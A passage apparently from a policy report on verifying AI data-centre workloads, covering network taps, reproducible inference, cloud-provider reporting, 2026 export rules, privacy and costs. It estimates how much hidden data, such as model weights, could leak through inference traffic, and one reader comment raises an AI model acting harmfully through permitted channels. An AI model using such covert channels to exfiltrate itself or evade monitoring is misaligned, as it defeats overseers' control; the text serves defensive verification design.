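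The building doesn't have to be perfectly sealed. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya calculates that secretly sending out 0.01% of the tokens it generates would take 160 to 320 kilobits per second. The fastest radio leaks from isolated computers that Cankaya found in the literature reached about 1 kilobit per second, at three metres in a laboratory. Shielding and jamming could slow such leaks further. The auditing room needs much stricter protection because it contains model weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But it might be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to guard.

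A limit on leaks is less useful against hidden work with a very short result, such as an undeclared experiment that runs for a week and produces a single number. To detect such work, the verifier would still need compute accounting.

### Traffic that nobody can reproduce

Traffic that passes through the tap can also hide information. To detect this, the verifier must be able to use the incoming data to recompute what the servers should have sent. If honest answers can differ slightly from the recomputed ones, the prover can use those differences to send out hidden information.

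Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied this problem for an attacker who hides a model's weights in its answers. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that when checks use a known sampling seed, an attacker could still hide about 0.1 bits per token, less than a two-hundredth of what an unchecked answer could carry. But 200,000 GPUs could generate 400 million tokens per second, which would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining gap in their design. Exact recomputation would close it, so reproducible inference matters even more here than in an ordinary audit.

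*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a rival design that measures the gap. The verifier's device records commitments to encrypted traffic. The prover must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. A token that the computation predicts with probability q contains −log₂ q bits of unexplained information, which is about 0.014 bits at 99% probability and 1 bit at 50%. The verifier can therefore bound the hidden output even when the results don't match exactly.

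Some traffic is unpredictable, such as servers' reports of temperatures, fan speeds and precise times, so the verifier can't recompute it. The agreement would have to fix the format of these reports and limit their number. It is unclear how burdensome this would be, because Cankaya had no data on the mix of traffic that crosses a data centre's outer link.

Encryption is another obstacle. If the prover holds the keys, it can give them to the auditing room after a session ends. But a TEE may keep its keys secret even from the machine's owner, and then nobody can decrypt the recorded traffic. A verifier who wanted both a daemon in a TEE and a network tap would have to make sure the TEE released what the audit needed.

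### What has been built

Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation of their gateway, which handled about 39 megabits per second (about 5 MB/s). They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could send out 40 GB/s, about 8,000 times as much. The simulation was written in Python, which is slow for this purpose, so its speed is a poor guide to what dedicated hardware could do. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

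The individual parts are more developed. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, under rules that require records fit for a legal audit. Published results for hashing circuits suggest that a mid-range reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second with an eighth of its logic. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden on a programmable network switch. It ran at 100 gigabits per second and tracked 200,000 connections, but its design required a single trusted party to control the switch. According to Cankaya, nobody has built a warden with its logic fixed in hardware, which a treaty would probably require.

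Comparing outputs before releasing them also has a precedent. TrustGuard puts a small chip between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The chip repeats the processor's arithmetic and holds back any output it can't confirm. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype with only 3,543 lines of hardware code. TrustGuard requires everyone to trust the chip, whereas Cankaya needs several parties' computers to check one another.

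Splitters are simple, but they may be hard to use inside the data centre. A splitter diverts perhaps 5% or 10% of the light, and some fast links have almost none to spare. Cankaya concluded from data from Meta's data centres that even a small loss would measurably increase the number of failed links. At the newest speeds, the diverted light would probably also need amplifying. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating whether splitters work at these speeds.

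Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing room. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 100 GPUs could prove almost 11,000 requests a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Karvonen and colleagues cite a much longer time, 18 days for a single 2,000-token answer. The two figures are consistent if the longer one counts a separate proof for each token, since 2,000 proofs of 803 seconds would take 18.6 days. Cankaya's estimate assumes one proof that checks the finished answer in a single pass. However, zkLLM calculates with integers, so its results don't exactly match those of an ordinary accelerator, and proving an exact match remains an open problem.

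### Objections from readers of the draft

Another reader comment on the draft objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would stop a computation from being exactly reproducible, and that any update could introduce one. The reader added that if monitored machines became slow and awkward to use, both honest and dishonest owners would move their work elsewhere. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader conceded the point for inference but not for training. The published evidence supports this distinction, since ReplayAudit and OPEN-1B both had to slow training down to make it reproducible.

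Another reader asked whether the system would rule out training across several data centres, which send each other huge amounts of data over cables that are hard to guard. The reader suggested matching the hashes that leave one site with those that arrive at another. Cankaya would sample the fibres at random, but expects the problem to become less pressing as single sites grow very large.

One comment pointed out that the AI model could be the adversary even if the prover is honest. If the model acted harmfully through permitted channels, its traffic would still pass every hash check. Deterrence might also fail, since a model may not care about being caught. Cankaya's design would preserve a record of what the model wrote, but someone would still have to recognize the harm.

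Several readers raised the possibility that a developer could compute outside the system. One said the parties would at least need a trustworthy way to track chips, because a tap can't record a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and left the problem to others. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains how much a small hidden site could matter for reinforcement learning, where most of the computing can go into generating and scoring answers, which looks like ordinary inference. A developer might do 95% of the work on monitored machines and the other 5%, which updates the weights, in a hidden data centre.

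Taps would make this harder. The developer would have to keep sending new weights past a tap to the monitored machines, possibly over a slow link. Some of the answers sent back might also not match what the declared model should have produced.

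## Who could require these records, and what would they disclose?

Few people who want a record of an accelerator's work need a guarded building with a tap on every cable. A customer disputing a bill needs much less than a state checking on a rival, and would have no right to demand more.

A customer needs entries for its own jobs that list the chip type, hours, model and token count. Accuracy matters most, because the customer knows which jobs it submitted and would notice a missing entry. The customer's auditor could check a sample without seeing any other tenant's entries.

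A national regulator needs to know how much computing each legal entity used in total, whether it was for training or inference, and which providers supplied it. If the regulator trusts the providers but not their customers, accuracy again matters most, especially in the field that names the customer, since a company could rent chips through a subsidiary or reseller. A company with its own data centre writes its own log, so the main concern there is completeness. Integrity becomes important in investigations. A regulator may ask for last year's records only after an AI system has caused harm, and to check that they haven't been altered, it needs hashes that were sent outside the company a year ago.

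The other party to an international agreement needs a record covering every accelerator in the country, because forbidden work could take place in a single unlogged data centre. Completeness matters most, and the other party may need very little detail. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, it only has to learn that no run exceeded it.

### What cloud providers already see

Cloud companies already hold much of the information a regulator would want. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that these companies act for regulators much as banks do under money-laundering rules. They would keep records, verify what their largest customers are doing and stop serving customers who break the rules. The proposal draws on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers.

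| Information | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | yes | partly |
| Number and type of accelerators, hours used | yes | hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | yes | yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each accelerator's cores and memory | some do | yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | no | not applicable |

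The number of chips and the hours are enough to rule out most customers, because few rent anything close to what a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that such a run would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. (At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough.)

The provider also knows the layout of its network. Two servers with no fast connection between them are unlikely to be working on the same training run. Tens of thousands of chips that share a fast network, run at a steady rate and send little to the internet are probably training a large model.

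Under the proposal, a provider would list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). A customer that wanted one of these configurations would prove its identity and declare what it planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with its own measurements, investigate unclear cases and report to the regulator only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

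A customer who split a training run among several providers would show each of them only part of it. Providers could share information to catch this, although that raises antitrust and confidentiality problems. The size of frontier runs also makes splitting harder. If the reporting threshold is just above today's largest runs and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer who wanted to stay below the threshold would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips.

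The scheme is weakest where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, as many of the leading ones are. The provider is then not an independent source, and both sides gain from a false report. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests whistleblower schemes, licences for providers and direct inspections here. A regulator would also have more reason to ask for evidence from TEEs, firmware or taps.

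### What the rules require in late 2026

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme in 2023, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later measures mostly concern the chips' location and who uses them.

The most important requirement is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing capacity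 fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule requires suppliers to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies there if someone reports on the shipments. Katten says the recipient must report monthly, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the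 reporting to the supplier.

These are records of customers and shipments, but two parts of the rule depend on what the chips run. The rule covers customers who train models for companies in restricted countries, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. A data centre that relied on the exemption might want a workload log to show that it qualifies, though none of these summaries mentions a duty to keep one.

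The Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An inventory would help with compute accounting but wouldn't show what the chips ran. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The version a House committee passed in March would also accept "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

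On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs must use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service was previously optional. It can show a chip's location but not what the chip ran.

The voluntary commitments are about the safety of models. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that technology executives signed an accord with President Trump in September that supports outside audits but has no legal weight. On 3 December, the White House announced that six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials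 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these commitments and mentions no records of accelerator workloads. But one control is meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, and an auditor could reasonably ask for logs to check it.

Some governments outside the United States ask data centres for totals. EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and incoming and outgoing traffic, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. A verifier could use such figures for compute accounting, but would need a workload log to compare them with.

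### What a log could give away

A log detailed enough to convince a verifier can also be useful to a competitor. The launch sizes in a daemon's log reflect the sizes of a model's matrices, and the number of launches per token gives some idea of how many layers the model has. A log of jobs reveals less about the model's design but more about the company's plans. A rival that saw twelve short training runs of increasing size, followed by a three-month job on 50,000 accelerators, could guess that the company had settled on a design and roughly when the new model would be ready. Inference entries would show when each customer was busy and how quickly its business was growing.

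Even machine measurements can be sensitive. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence collects each machine's IP addresses, among other data. Foreign cloud companies must now send such data to an American company, and Eastland reports that the software can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and lets customers inspect sample output, so they can at least check what leaves their machines.

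Designers of verification systems have proposed several ways to limit what a verifier learns. One is for the prover to hand over only hashes, which hide the log's contents but still reveal how many entries there are and when they arrived. If the prover doesn't add a random number before hashing, identical hashes also reveal that two customers use the same model.

The verifier can instead ask questions with very short answers, as in Rowstron's system. Even a one-bit answer can reveal something harmful, such as whether a tenant is training a model for the defence ministry, so the parties would also have to agree on the questions. Cankaya's auditing room protects the data better by keeping the analysis inside the prover's building, but both sides have to trust the room.

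The simplest way to protect most people is to exempt them. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the rules only to customers who use very large amounts of computing, with closer attention to those who have broken rules before. The export rule's threshold indicates the scale. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 750 H100s could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly a tenth of a 10²⁶ run. With an exemption at that level, the rules would leave out nearly all users and still cover the largest training runs, provided the regulator could add up each customer's use across providers.

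For the remaining customers, the provider could give the regulator only high-level usage figures, unless details were needed for enforcement or court proceedings. If a customer were based in an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government instead of to the US government.

### Trust, surveillance and false accusations

Supporters argue that verifiable records would allow trade and agreements that distrust now prevents. For example, the US government requires export licences for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. A data centre that could prove who used its chips, and for what, would have a stronger case for a licence than one that could not. *Governing Through the Cloud* also considers giving countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt oversight rules, but warns that this could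 hurt the US chip industry.

A similar argument applies to agreements between rival states. Two rivals are unlikely to limit their training runs if neither can check on the other, and neither will open its data centres if inspectors could copy its models. Records that let each state check the other's training runs but reveal little else could remove both obstacles. This seems right, but a state might still refuse an agreement for other reasons, such as believing that it is ahead.

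Critics fear that governments would use the records for surveillance. *Governing Through the Cloud* itself provides some of the evidence. In 2022, the US government used foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work. The EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The proposed remedy is confidential computing, which would prevent providers from reading customers' code and prompts, and therefore from disclosing them. It wouldn't protect customers' names, payments or hours of use, which the provider needs for billing.

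A scheme that relies on cloud providers would also give them more power. Several of them develop AI models, so they would be checking on competitors and could cut off a competitor's access to chips. Rules that separate a provider's oversight staff from its AI business would help, but the regulator would have to check that the provider followed them.

Any automated check risks false accusations. The classifiers that reached 95% accuracy did so mostly on workloads the researchers had run themselves, and real customers' jobs vary more. Suppose a provider checks 200 large customers and one of them is breaking the rules. A 5% error rate would flag about ten innocent customers and might miss the guilty one. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that even this rate may be too high and recommends a follow-up investigation before any report. Verifiable logs could give innocent customers evidence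 to answer the accusation.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association also questioned whether chip tracking would work, calling the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do it. The staff put nothing in writing. Tracking a chip's location is also much easier than proving what it computed, so these statements are weak evidence about whether workload logs are feasible.

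### What it would cost

Buying 100,000 H100s at Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Cankaya's target for verification equipment, 1% to 10% of the hardware's cost, would then be $30 million to $300 million. The table converts the slowdowns from published tests into the price of the chips whose work the owner would lose.

| Measure | Published estimate | Cost for 100,000 H100s |
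|---|---|---|
| Storing recorded traffic (Cankaya and colleagues) | up to 1,260 petabytes a year | about €22.5 million for drives |
| TEE for inference (Asad and Grunseid) | 1–3% slower | $30–90 million |
| TEE for training (Asad and Grunseid) | 10–13% slower | $300–390 million |
| Repeatable training (Xia and colleagues) | 13–50% longer | $350 million to $1 billion |

The slowdowns come from tests on a single server or a small model, so they could be quite different on a large cluster. Still, lost speed would probably cost an owner far more than recording devices would, since Cankaya expects the parts for taps on the outer links to cost less than $1 million even for 200,000 GPUs. Research on speeding up repeatable training could therefore save more money than making the taps cheaper.

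Staff costs are harder to estimate. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is free, but customer checks, audits and legal advice still cost a small provider more per chip than a large one. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such costs could keep small companies out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud providers. It suggests that standards agencies support open-source verification tools that any provider could use.
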